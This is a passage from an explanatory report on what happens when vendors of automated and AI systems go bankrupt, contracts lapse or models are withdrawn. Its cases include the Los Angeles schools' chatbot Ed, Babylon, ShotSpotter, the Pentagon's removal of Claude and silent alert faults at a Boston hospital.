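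Whiteley says nobody replied to his first messages. The inspector general's staff interviewed him on 2 July, a day after his claims appeared in the press, but the office's 2024 and 2025 reports to the school board do not mention AllHere. Carvalho promised a task force of independent experts and expected it to finish its work in about three months. Two years later, the district had disclosed no progress or findings, according to Seshadri (2026).

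The insolvency therefore explains only part of the silence. It scattered the engineers who knew where the data had gone, but the district had received a detailed warning while AllHere was still trading and about half the contract price was still unpaid. In Bovens's terms, the district was a forum that could have demanded an explanation from the actor, AllHere, at that point but did not.

### What the district owned

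A district spokesperson insisted that Ed "belongs to Los Angeles Unified", and under the contract this was largely right. The district retained the rights to the chatbot and would receive a 2% royalty if other districts used it. The contract, which Young (2024) obtained for the article *An Education Chatbot Company Collapsed. Where Did the Student Data Go?*, also made all data from the project the district's exclusive property.

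These rights would have helped the district stop others from copying Ed, but they did not give it the means to run Ed. The chatbot sent its prompts to a Microsoft AI service and drew on several databases of student records. AllHere's staff moderated the conversations and were still expanding the set of questions it could answer. James Wiley, an education market analyst, told Chapman in the first days of the collapse that the damage would depend on how much of the program the district had brought in-house. The district had evidently not brought enough in-house, since the chatbot went offline and did not return.

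The right to the data was similarly weak. AllHere had to delete a student's information on request, but most of its staff had gone, and the district needed someone still at the company who could delete the information and prove they had done so. Whiteley had also alleged that outside companies were logging the data, and deleting AllHere's copy would not remove any such logs.

If the district's account is accurate, Ed was never an orphaned system after June 2024, because the district switched it off. That was probably the right decision for a chatbot that handled children's records and had lost its moderators. Families also lost little, since few had used it and the portal still worked. A district that relied on a vendor's model to assign special-education support could not have switched it off so easily.

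Miami-Dade's schools, another AllHere customer with more active users, received the company's email about the furloughs on 18 June 2024. According to Government Technology's *AI Company Collected $1.6M from Miami-Dade Schools Before Bankruptcy*, an administrator said at a hearing that September that the chatbot had more than 3,000 users and that the school system could no longer communicate with them. The school system still knew who its students and parents were, but it had lost the channel they had been using to ask for help. Staff removed the chat option from the schools' app and threw away the leaflets promoting it.

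### Who takes control of an insolvent vendor

Insolvent American companies mostly file under one of two chapters of the Bankruptcy Code. In a Chapter 7 liquidation, a trustee sells what the company owns and divides the money among its creditors. Chapter 11 lets the company keep operating, usually under its existing managers, while it reorganises its debts. AllHere filed under Chapter 7, so its customers could expect little beyond a share of whatever the trustee raised.

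The bankruptcy filing triggers an automatic stay, which bars creditors from suing the company, seizing its property or collecting old debts without the court's permission. This prevents the first creditors to act from taking everything. The stay also restricts customers. A school district that wants to cancel its contract may need the court's permission, and a clause that lets it leave solely because the vendor has gone bankrupt is generally unenforceable.

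The trustee then decides whether to assume or reject each contract that both sides have yet to complete. If the trustee assumes a contract, the company must make good its past defaults and perform, or transfer the contract to a buyer who will. If the trustee rejects it, the company stops performing, and the customer can claim damages like any other creditor. In Chapter 7, if the trustee does nothing, such a contract counts as rejected after 60 days unless the court allows more time. For AllHere's contract in Los Angeles, that period would have ended in mid-October 2024.

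A customer that claims damages from an insolvent vendor can recover only from what the company has left. *Ed tech startup behind L.A. schools' failed $6M AI chatbot files for bankruptcy* (Keierleber, 2024) describes AllHere's accounts at the September hearing. The company listed nearly $2.9 million in property against $1.75 million in liabilities, but $2.88 million of that property was the unpaid part of the Los Angeles contract. Jackson conceded that AllHere could not collect it because it had not done the work. The rest was mostly $18,000 in savings and the founder's $500 laptop, for which she would not provide the password. If nothing else had sold, creditors would have received about one cent for every dollar owed, before deducting the costs of the case.

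AllHere also listed the chatbot's source code, giving its value as "unknown". A trustee can sell only what the company owns, and the district maintained that it owned Ed. Someone would have had to work out which code AllHere had written for Los Angeles and which was part of a general product it could offer elsewhere. One other district, Weehawken in New Jersey, had wanted to use the same chatbot platform.

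If a company's privacy policy promises customers not to pass on their personal information, a trustee generally cannot break that promise by selling the information unless the court approves, after an independent ombudsman has had a chance to advise on privacy. A trained model may have learned from customers' records, and a buyer may want it for that reason. But the model isn't itself a list of customers, so the rule doesn't clearly cover it.

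A business that still has users and staff has better prospects. When the owner of Epic!, a children's reading service, went through Chapter 11, a trustee kept the business running and sold its assets at auction for $95.1 million, according to the trustee's own lawyers in Jenner & Block's *Jenner and Block and Novo Advisors Lead Epic Creations Trustee to Generate Nearly $100 Million in Asset Sales*. Buyers pay for expected income, so a system's chance of survival depends more on how profitable it is than on how badly the customer needs it.

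In early 2026, lawyers were still writing about AI vendor bankruptcies mostly as future events. The first part of Law360's *If Your AI Vendor Goes Bankrupt* (2026) calls such cases inevitable and finds that neither the Bankruptcy Code nor bankruptcy practice has fully adapted to AI. The second part considers whether AI vendors might count as utilities. That status would mainly help a customer that is itself bankrupt, because a utility such as an electricity company cannot cut off a business merely for entering bankruptcy. A solvent customer has no matching right to continued supply when its vendor goes bankrupt.

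### The right to keep using licensed software

Section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code gives some customers a better option than claiming damages. If a trustee rejects a licence of intellectual property, the customer may either treat the contract as over or keep its rights under the licence. Congress added the section in 1988, after a federal appeals court let a bankrupt company reject a licence and so deprive another firm of the technology it was using.

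If the hypothetical city's vendor went bankrupt in the United States and its trustee rejected the city's licence, the city could keep using the model for the rest of the licence period, including any extension it was entitled to take. It could also demand a copy of the source code if the contract or a related agreement promised one, and the trustee could not stop it from collecting a copy held by someone else.

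In return, the city must keep paying its licence fees in full. It may not deduct the cost of annual retraining it no longer receives, although it can still file a claim for that loss. If the contract charges a single fee of $100,000 for the licence and support, the city may owe the whole sum for a model that nobody maintains. Separate prices for the two would avoid much of this problem, but the city has to negotiate them before the vendor is in financial trouble.

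The section protects rights "as such rights existed immediately before the case commenced". The city can keep the model as it was on that day, but it cannot make the trustee correct the model when the earnings limit changes, or continue hosting it. A customer that sends its cases to the vendor's servers may have a service contract and no licence worth keeping. Even a valid licence to use software on a server is of little use once the server is off.

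The section may not cover every part of an AI system. The Bankruptcy Code's definition of intellectual property includes trade secrets, patents and copyrighted works. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, could well be a trade secret, but whether copyright protects them is unsettled. A vendor also cannot license what belongs to another company. AllHere's trustee could not have given anyone a right to the language model behind Ed, because AllHere was only a customer of the company that owned it.

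Section 365(n) is therefore most useful for an installed system that already works and needs few changes. Los Angeles, by contrast, owned its chatbot and had little need for a licence, but it needed hosting, moderation and further development.

### How Babylon's services fared in three countries

English law has no close equivalent of section 365(n). An English company in difficulty often goes into administration, in which a licensed insolvency practitioner takes over from the directors and tries to rescue the company or get more for creditors than an immediate liquidation would. A moratorium, similar to the American stay, restricts creditors from taking action against the company. The administrator cannot formally cancel a licence but may decline to perform the contract. Whether the customer can keep using the software depends largely on the licence terms and on whoever buys the business.

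The failure of Babylon, a London digital health company, in August 2023 shows how much can depend on the buyer. It offered video consultations and an AI symptom checker. On 7 August Babylon (2023) announced that a planned merger had fallen through and that it was seeking other options for its British business. It soon filed notice that it intended to appoint administrators, which protected it from creditors for ten days, according to PYMNTS's *Babylon Holdings' Financial Difficulties Mount After Merger Failure*. Administrators took over the UK holding company on 30 August, as The Gazette's *Appointment of Administrators* (2023) records.

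Babylon's UK business had a buyer by the next day. eMed, an American company that sold home testing kits, took the clinical services, which the administrators expected to carry on as normal. *Babylon finds buyer for its UK business* (Nicol-Schwarz, 2023) reports that the subsidiary that held Babylon's AI, including the symptom checker, had also filed for administration. Healthcare Dive (2023) cites a company filing that says eMed acquired "substantially all" of the UK assets. These may have included the AI, but what happened to the symptom checker is harder to trace than what happened to the doctors and contracts.

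The 100,000 patients of GP at Hand, a National Health Service practice that used Babylon's technology, were better protected. The practice was a separate partnership of doctors, so it did not enter insolvency with the group and still owed its patients care whatever happened to the app. Pulse's *GP at Hand 'not impacted' by Babylon UK insolvency* explains that the practice's contract was with a Babylon company that also stayed solvent. Local health officials were in regular contact with the practice.

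In the United States, Babylon put two subsidiaries into Chapter 7 on 9 August. Becker's Hospital Review's *Babylon Health files for bankruptcy* reports that each had hundreds of creditors and liabilities of $100 million to $500 million. The company shut down its core American operations instead of selling them as a working service.

The largest loss of service was in Rwanda, where Babylon's subsidiary Babyl signed a ten-year partnership with the government in March 2020. Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health files for US Chapter 7 bankruptcy, winding down Babyl Rwanda* reports that Babyl had about 2.8 million registered users by the end of 2022, a fifth of the population. allAfrica reported that the health ministry held talks with Babyl about continuing the service, but it closed. ICTworks, a blog on technology in development, writes that users lost access "overnight". That probably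 overstates the speed, because The EastAfrican's *UK firm Babylon's woes impact Rwandan healthcare* described clinicians still seeing patients six days a week after the parent company's troubles began. The ten-year agreement lasted less than four years, and the government had not secured a way to run the service without the London company.

### Unfinished apps and unsupported implants

Builder.ai, another London company, sold custom apps that it claimed to assemble largely with AI. It had raised about $450 million from investors including Microsoft, and collapsed in May 2025 after a lender took most of the cash in its accounts. Its customers were often small businesses, and because each app was custom, no single buyer could rescue them all by keeping one product online. Customers that already had the full source code of their app could take it to another developer, but those with a half-built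 app, or one running in Builder.ai's own cloud account, first needed someone at the insolvent company to release the code and data.

A vendor can also abandon its customers without entering bankruptcy. Second Sight, a Californian company, made retinal implants that gave blind people limited artificial vision. A camera in the user's glasses sent images to a wearable processor, which drove electrodes in the eye. The company stopped making its main implant in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in March 2020. It then raised new money, turned to a different device and merged with another firm in 2022. An IEEE Spectrum investigation that year found that more than 350 people had received Second Sight's implants and that some were depending on ageing equipment they could not get repaired.

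The implants depended on the vendor's hardware, software and knowledge much as AI systems do, though they were not AI systems in the present sense. No one reliably took over their support. Because there was no insolvency, the patients also had no trustee or court to put their case to. A contract that protects a customer only when the vendor goes bankrupt would not have helped them.

### What an escrow deposit would have to contain

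Escrow is the usual contractual protection against these risks. The vendor deposits its source code with an independent agent, which releases it to the customer if an agreed event occurs, such as bankruptcy or a failure to provide support. The customer can then maintain the software itself or hire someone else to do it. Conventional software is sometimes fairly easy to rebuild, because a complete set of code and instructions should produce the same program.

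The code for an AI system is usually of little use without the trained model. If the city received only the code for its screening model, it would have instructions for training a new model but nothing to run tonight. With the trained model's weights, it could resume scoring. To retrain the model for the new earnings limit, it would also need the training data, the program that cleaned the data, the exact versions of the supporting software and a record of choices such as the threshold of 70. The vendor may have no right to deposit some of the data, particularly other cities' benefit records. Even with all of this, the new model might flag different families from the old one, because training usually involves some randomness.

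A model-dependent service such as Ed is harder still. Los Angeles does not appear to have announced any escrow release, but the published descriptions of Ed are detailed enough to show how far a deposit could have helped:

| What Ed relied on | Could AllHere have deposited it? | What the district would still have needed |
|---|---|---|
| Source code and standing instructions to the model | Yes | Engineers able to build and correct it |
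| A language model reached through Microsoft | No, AllHere did not own it | Its own account and a suitable model still on offer |
| Connections to student records | Settings and documentation only | New access keys and staff who understood the data |
| The set of questions Ed could answer | Yes, if the copy was recent | People to keep expanding and checking it |
| Human moderators | No | Trained replacements |

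The district could have met most of these needs with enough money and time. It presumably had staff who understood the student records, and it could have opened an account with Microsoft. Restoring Ed would still have been more like starting a new project than regaining access to an existing one. Whiteley thought it might be more efficient to start again, because AI had advanced so much in a year.

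The deposit's release conditions matter as much as its contents. AllHere furloughed its staff on 14 June and filed for bankruptcy on 13 August, so a deposit tied to the bankruptcy filing would not have been released until 60 days after the service had effectively failed. A condition tied to the loss of support would have worked sooner, but a vendor may dispute that support has stopped, as AllHere could have done by pointing to Jackson's small team. The deposit also has to be current. Ed was still changing when AllHere collapsed, so a copy from the March launch would have lacked three months of work.

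Escrow agents offer several kinds of checks. The cheapest confirms that the files are there and readable, a more thorough one builds the software from them, and the most demanding runs the result and compares it with the live system. The cheapest check proves very little for an AI system, because a folder can contain every file on the list and still lack a data table that the model reads each night.

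There is little public evidence that escrow releases work, because the agreements are private and much of the published experience comes from companies that sell escrow. Even a count of releases would not show how often they help, since a customer may receive a perfect deposit and never manage to use it. There is no documented example of a customer rebuilding an AI system from escrow among the failures described here. Escrow may still work, but a customer should not rely on an untested deposit.

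A customer can run its own test of the deposit while the vendor is still solvent. The city could give the deposit to engineers who have never worked for the vendor and ask them to score 1,000 old applications without the vendor's help. If their scores match the live model's, the city knows that the deposit was sufficient on that day. If the engineers get stuck because a password or data table is missing, the vendor can still supply it.

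## What happens when the contract ends or the underlying model is withdrawn?

A vendor's obligations to a customer can end while the vendor is still in business. The hypothetical city's support contract expired in the fourth year, when the two engineers who understood its model still worked for the larger firm. A customer can also lose the model behind a system years before its contract ends, because the model's developer retires it or a government orders people to stop using it. A system often keeps running after its contract expires, but with fewer people obliged to look after it. If the model is withdrawn, the customer has to change the system whether or not it is ready to.

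### Gunshot sensors that outlasted their contracts

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones on poles and buildings that listens for possible gunfire. Its maker, which renamed itself SoundThinking in 2023, checks the sensor data at a review centre before sending an alert to the police. Cities pay for software that shows officers the alerts, but they don't buy the sensors. When a contract ends, the city loses its right to the alerts, and the company still owns the microphones in the city's streets.

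In 2024, South Side Weekly and WIRED found from internal emails that the company had not always switched these microphones off. Local reporters had looked into the issue in Indianapolis a few months earlier, and a new case emerged in New Bedford, Massachusetts, in 2026.

| City | End of the arrangement | What continued | What the police said |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Antonio | Contract expired in autumn 2017 | "Test alerts" to police, according to a company email of August 2023 | They never asked for help after the contract |
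| San Diego | Contract expired in September 2021 | Sensors, test alerts and at least one report on a shooting | The equipment had been off since the expiry |
| Indianapolis | Trial ended in December 2022 | Sensors still in place in early 2024, possibly recording | Sensors were the company's responsibility |
| New Bedford | Contract ended on 30 June 2026 | Alerts to officers in August 2026 | The company was still providing the service during talks |

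The evidence is strongest for San Diego. In December 2022 a SoundThinking manager estimated that a few hundred sensors remained there and described them as "active even if the market isn't". Records that reporters obtained under California's public records law show that in October 2021, a month after the contract expired, the company sent an officer the location of a shooting and the number of rounds at the police department's request. The department had told the reporters that it never asked the company for help with a shooting. SoundThinking's support staff also kept addressing the department as a "ShotSpotter Customer" for more than 15 months after the contract expired. The company declined to answer detailed questions and said that former employees had disclosed its information illegally. The emails leave little doubt that some sensors stayed on, but they don't show how often police acted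 on the data.

Indianapolis had only tested the system. Mirror Indy's *Indy's ShotSpotter pilot is over, so why are the sensors still there?* describes how reporters visited several of the 69 locations in the leaked data and found the sensors still in place. A police spokesman said that any sensors from the trial "are the responsibility of the company" and that the department had no access to them. The department had never known exactly where they were. The police couldn't switch off equipment that belonged to someone else. But another company in the trial confirmed that it had removed its technology, so the city could presumably have made removal a condition of taking part.

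Police in New Bedford openly confirmed that their ShotSpotter service was continuing. In *ShotSpotter may not shut down in New Bedford after all*, Bianchi and Lennon (2026) reported for The New Bedford Light that officers responded to an alert on 20 August, seven weeks after the contract ended, and found shell casings and a damaged house. The president of the police union had assumed the system would be off, but he had received seven notifications in 30 days. A police spokeswoman said the company had kept the service going in the hope of agreeing new terms. A few weeks earlier, the police chief had told residents that the department had cancelled the contract because ShotSpotter was not worth its cost, about $800,000 over five years.

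SoundThinking's explanation, in its annual report for 2025, is that government renewals are slow and "we may be providing our service for months past the contract expiration date". This is reasonable for New Bedford, where the two sides were still negotiating and at least one of the alerts was evidently right. It doesn't explain San Antonio, where the company's engineers were discussing test alerts almost six years after the contract ended. An organiser who campaigned against ShotSpotter in Chicago called the practice a business decision, and a working network would make it easier to win a city back.

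In all four cities, SoundThinking held the data and could switch the sensors off. The police could stop acting on alerts, and a city could ask the company to remove its equipment. The police department still had to answer for what its officers did when they arrived, wherever the alert came from. In 2021, for example, a Chicago police officer killed 13-year-old Adam Toledo while responding to a ShotSpotter alert. Chicago had a contract at the time, which gave it a formal way to question the company about its alerts. A city that receives alerts as a favour has little basis for holding the company to account if they are wrong.

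New Bedford's police department was accountable for using its system and could ask the company to stop, so the system was not orphaned. Oversight was weaker. A 2022 San Diego ordinance requires the police to publish a list of their surveillance technologies, but ShotSpotter was not on it. The city council had little reason to ask about a system that had officially ended the year before.

### What a lapsed maintenance contract takes away

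Under most software contracts, the vendor agrees to maintain and support the product as well as deliver it. The vendor supplies patches, which are small updates that fix faults and security holes, and must respond when the customer reports a problem. It may also monitor the system's results and retrain the model on recent data. When the contract ends, a vendor that hosts the software can close the customer's account. Software installed on the customer's own computers usually keeps running without this maintenance and support.

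The hypothetical city would have noticed nothing on the day its contract expired. A missing patch does no harm until somebody finds a security hole, and the model did not need retraining until the council raised the earnings limit. By then more than a year had passed, and staff had less reason to connect the late payments with the lapsed contract.

Some of this work is fairly easy to hand over. The city's IT staff can update the server's operating system, and another firm can take over the support line. Retraining is harder, because a new firm would need the training data and the original settings, just as it would with an escrow deposit. Updating the server may also stop the old model from working. Staff then have to choose between leaving known security holes open and having a benefits system that won't start, and they may well put the update off.

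An expired contract often does less damage in its first month than in its third year. That delay makes ending the contract easy to justify. A manager who cancels a $60,000 maintenance contract can point to the saving at once, while the cost may fall on a different department after the manager has left.

### The near-lapse of the CVE list

A customer with a valid maintenance contract also depends on services for which it has no contract. One is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which has catalogued publicly known security flaws under standard numbers since 1999. With these numbers, people can recognize that a software company and a security researcher mean the same flaw even if they describe it differently. Many security scanners compare the software on a customer's machines with lists built on these numbers.

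MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, runs the programme with money from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). On 15 April 2025 a MITRE vice-president, Yosry Barsoum, warned the programme's board in a letter that the contract would expire the next day. He expected a break in service to harm national vulnerability databases, security tools and the organisations that respond to attacks. Just before the contract ran out, CISA used an option to extend it by 11 months. CISA said that there would be no gap in the service.

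The existing records would have stayed online. The danger was that flaws discovered later might not be added. Many software companies can assign numbers to flaws themselves, but they rely on a system that MITRE coordinates. If new entries had slowed or stopped, a scanner in the city's IT department would still have run every night but found fewer problems each month, and a manager might have mistaken the decline for better security.

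The contract was extended in time, so nobody can say how much damage a lapse would have done. MITRE also had an interest in stressing the danger, because it held the contract. But some members of the programme's board took the risk seriously enough to announce a separate foundation on 16 April, citing the list's dependence on a single government sponsor. Few organisations using the list could have known that it depended on a contract until that week, when the contract had one day left to run.

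### How much notice customers get of a model retirement

Model retirement is when a vendor withdraws a model version that customers' systems depend on. Developers do this mainly because old versions take up expensive computing capacity that they would rather use for newer ones. After the retirement date, requests to the old version fail. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as it exists, but this promise does not give customers a right to keep using them.

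The companies publish their notice periods for businesses that connect their own software to a model. In 2025 their documentation gave these terms:

| Company | Notice before retirement |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models |
| Microsoft, for OpenAI models on its Azure service | At least 60 days, or 30 days for preview versions |
| Amazon, for models on its Bedrock service | At least six months, with retirement no sooner than a year after launch |
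| OpenAI | A date for each model, such as three months' notice for the GPT-4.5 preview |

The notice customers get before a model is withdrawn can depend on which company sells them access to it. People who use a model through a chat application may get less notice, or none. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5, and restored it for paying subscribers within days, after they complained. Businesses whose own software used GPT-4o kept access throughout.

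Notice also has to reach someone who can act on it. The model's developer notifies the account holder, which is often the application's vendor rather than the city. The vendor may pass the warning on, or it may switch models without telling anyone. If the city holds the account, the warning could go to an analyst who registered it and has since retired, and the 60 days may pass before anyone at the city learns of the deadline.

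### Why a new model can change decisions without an obvious fault

A replacement model usually accepts the same requests as the old one and returns answers in much the same form, so the software around it keeps working and the engineers who made the change see no errors. But the two models can still give different answers about the same person.

Suppose the city's vendor had used a large language model to score applications from 0 to 100, again with manual review above 70. Out of 10,000 applications, the old and new models each send 800 to review, but only 600 of these are the same. The monthly number of reviews and the staff's workload don't change. But 200 families whose applications the old model would have let through now wait six weeks for money, and 200 applications it would have sent to review go unchecked. Even if the new model is more accurate overall, the city would still have to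 explain to a family whose payment was delayed why an application like last year's had a different result.

Replacing the model can also change which applications get reviewed if the threshold stays fixed. If the new model tends to score everyone four points higher, applications that used to score 67 to 70 will now go to review, even though nobody at the city decided to be stricter. The vendor could correct this by raising the threshold to 74, but only after someone has compared the two models' scores.

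*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The March version correctly identified whether numbers were prime 84% of the time, while the June version did so 51% of the time, which is close to chance. The researchers attributed the drop partly to the June version's weaker response to requests to reason step by step. In a programming test, the share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. A person would have ignored these marks, but they would have caused a program that ran the answers automatically to fail.

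These figures describe very old models, and newer ones are far better at both tasks. They are still evidence that two versions with the same name can behave quite differently when given the same instructions. They also show that some changes are much easier to catch than others, because code that doesn't run produces an error at once, while a wrong yes or no looks exactly like a right one.

A customer can reduce the risk by requesting a dated version of a model instead of a general name that the developer may redirect to a newer version. This keeps the model the same only until its retirement date. Some services then move the customer to a newer version automatically, which avoids an interruption but makes the change easier to miss. The city can best compare the models during the notice period, when it can send the same old applications to both and examine every disagreement. After the old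 model is withdrawn, the city can compare the new one only with the answers it saved.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

A government order can take a model out of service without notice. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

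The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Some US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 a few days earlier. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft also had to wait for those services to restore it.

The suspension probably caused less disruption than its length of nearly three weeks suggests. Anthropic had released the models only three days before the order, so few customers could have built much on them, and its older models stayed available. A similar order against a model that hospitals or benefit offices had used for a year would be far more serious. Their contracts might promise 60 days' notice before a model is retired, but no vendor can guarantee that a government will give that much notice of an order.

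### The US government's order to stop using Claude

An earlier dispute showed how long a large customer can take to replace a model. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which can select and fire on targets without a person's approval. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to "immediately cease all use" of the company's technology (quoted in ExecutiveGov), but he gave the Pentagon and other agencies that already used Claude six months to phase it out.

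Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered the Pentagon to bar its contractors from any commercial activity with the company (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud*, 2026). A later memo, described in Alper's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026), required officials to remove Anthropic's products first from systems that supported critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defence. Contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, which then had to certify that they had complied by the end of a 180-day period. The memo also allowed for exemptions.

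The deadline moved twice. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August. The memo of 6 March gave 180 days, which would have ended on 2 September. Breaking Defense (2026) obtained a second memo, dated 2 April, which restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September. The two memos were almost identical, but the second no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk.

The wording probably changed because a federal court in California had temporarily blocked the president's order and one of the supply-chain designations. The court ruled on 26 March, and the ruling took effect on 2 April. The General Services Administration restored Anthropic's technology to its previous status on 3 April, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Civilian agencies could therefore return to Claude after about five weeks,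 while the Pentagon continued to remove it.

### Why the removal took seven months

The Pentagon had built Claude into other systems. BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) explains that the department used it to analyse intelligence through a system called Maven and had to move that work to other models. Claude helped staff sort satellite images and drone footage and identify possible targets. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* notes that engineers had to disconnect Claude from each system separately, and that any replacement needed security approval before it could enter a classified system. Users had learned over months which requests Claude handled badly, and they had to learn this again for another model, which would have different weaknesses.

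Goodwin and Salem (2026) point out in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?* that the contractors Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon all offered Claude within products that federal agencies already used. They add that programmers cannot readily identify code that an AI tool wrote. Even a contractor able to certify that its staff had stopped using Claude could hardly rule out that Claude had written part of the software it had bought from others.

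Goodwin and Salem also read the six-month phase-out as a sign that institutional pressure motivated the ban more than any legitimate concern about national security did. But their own account suggests a simpler explanation, that a department which depends on a model in many places cannot remove it in a week, however worried it is.

By September, officials said about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that they expected to finish within weeks. The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026) relays the BBC's finding that military staff were still using Claude at the start of October, including for operations against Iran. The removal took a little over seven months and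 ended slightly after the last of the three deadlines.

The Pentagon is an unusual customer, with classified networks and slow approvals, and it was moving to other companies' models. A city replacing a model with the same developer's next version should need far less time. But the Pentagon had the authority to make this work a priority, and several large suppliers were competing to replace Claude. Sixty days would be very short for a hospital or bank that had built a model into several systems and had few engineers to test a new one.

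### The legal position at the end of 2026

Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California permanently blocked both the president's order to the agencies and the designation in the case before her. She found that the designation was unlawful retaliation and that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). But her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

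On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. Huamani (2026) quotes the majority's view in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing tasks the department considered authorised. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing. The full court had not decided whether to grant one by 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it probably would. A victory for Anthropic could end the remaining designation but would not oblige the Pentagon to put Claude back into its systems.

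## How long can an unattended system fail before anyone notices?

When a computer system crashes, its users usually complain within minutes because they can't work. A silent failure produces no error message, so the system appears to work and the fault can go unnoticed for a very long time. In four well-documented faults at one Boston hospital, the detection lag, which is the time between the start of a failure and its discovery, ranged from almost nothing to more than three years, even though specialists looked after the software throughout. A system that has lost its owner has fewer people in a position to notice a failure.

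### Why some failures produce no warning

Software that flags problems produces nothing when there are no problems. If the hypothetical city's model flagged no applications one day, the staff who review flagged applications would see nothing new in their queue. They couldn't tell from the queue whether every application was in order or the nightly job had stopped.

A fault can also begin outside the system. Suppose the office that supplies the weekly earnings file starts sending monthly pay instead. The new figures are still numbers in the right column, so the program accepts them. A driver who earns $600 a week now appears to earn $2,600 a week, and the model flags her. The people who changed the file may not know the model exists.

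People harmed by a failure see only their own cases. The bus driver knows that her money is late, but not that 300 other families are waiting for the same reason, so she complains about a delay rather than a fault. People whom Michigan's automated system wrongly accused of unemployment fraud were in a similar position. Something that never arrives is even harder to notice. A patient whose doctor should have received a reminder to order a test has probably never heard of the reminder.

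### Four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital

Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four faults in the alerts that doctors at Brigham and Women's Hospital saw in their electronic records system. Staff had written the alert rules by hand, so the software was not AI in today's sense, but it did a similar job, checking each patient's record and advising the doctor.

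One alert suggested a thyroid test for any patient who had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had not had the test within the past year. Amiodarone treats irregular heart rhythms but often disturbs the thyroid. In November 2009 the records system's internal code for the drug changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert's rule, which still checked for 40.

Patients who were already taking amiodarone kept the old code in their records, so the alert still worked for them. It failed only for patients who started the drug after the code changed. None of them were due an alert in their first year, so for 12 months the broken alert behaved exactly like a working one. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as patients with the new code replaced those who stopped taking the drug.

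Adam Wright found the fault by chance in February 2013. He was demonstrating the records system for a comparison of several vendors' products, and the alert did not appear for test patients who should have triggered it. The hospital corrected the rule the next day, about 39 months after the fault began.

To estimate how many alerts were lost, the researchers fitted a straight line to daily alert counts from normal periods, allowing for gradual growth and quieter weekends. By this estimate, a working rule would have produced 33,293 alerts during the faulty period, but the system issued 23,519, leaving 9,774 missing. One patient can trigger the same alert several times, so the missing alerts concerned fewer than 9,774 patients.

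This discovery led the team to graph each of the system's 201 active alerts. An alert that told doctors to order lead tests for two-year-olds had stopped in 2009 and started again in 2011, while the alerts for children of one, three and four had carried on. Massachusetts law requires regular lead testing of children. Somebody had, apparently by accident, added conditions to the rule about the child's sex and whether the child smoked. These two conditions did not specify which answers counted, so the program treated them as false for every child.

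Somebody later removed the two conditions, and the alert started working again before the researchers knew it had failed. Staff were supposed to record every change in a database, but it showed no edits to the rule since 2006, and the automatic log was also faulty. The team had to restore old backup tapes to work out what had happened.

| Alert | Start of fault | End of fault | When staff noticed | Estimated effect |
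|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid tests for patients on amiodarone | November 2009 | February 2013 | After about 39 months, by chance | 9,774 alerts missing |
| Lead tests for two-year-olds | 2009 | 2011, after 850 days | More than three years after it began, from a graph | 176,708 alerts missing |
| Reminders of all kinds | Weekend of a software upgrade | Within days | Immediately, from users | 859,182 extra alerts |
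| Anti-clotting drugs for heart patients | 2012, after a server restarted | 19 days later | Almost immediately, from users | 69,592 extra alerts |

The two faults that produced extra alerts were easy to notice. In one, the system suggested mammograms and cholesterol tests for a healthy two-month-old boy after the upgrade. In the other, a separate drug-classification service stopped classifying any drug as preventing clots, so the alert recommended drugs such as aspirin for patients already taking them.

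Four faults at one hospital are too few to show how long faults typically go unnoticed. Wright and colleagues also found the lead fault by looking for odd shapes in graphs, so they could have missed any fault that left a graph looking normal. Still, users reported extra alerts almost at once, while nobody is known to have reported the missing ones.

### How common such faults are

Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospitals' clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had seen at least one such fault at their organisation, and 11 saw four or more a year. Twenty-four had learned of faults from user reports, nine from continuous testing and six from reviewing performance reports. None was totally confident of catching every fault before it reached users, and 18 had little or no confidence.

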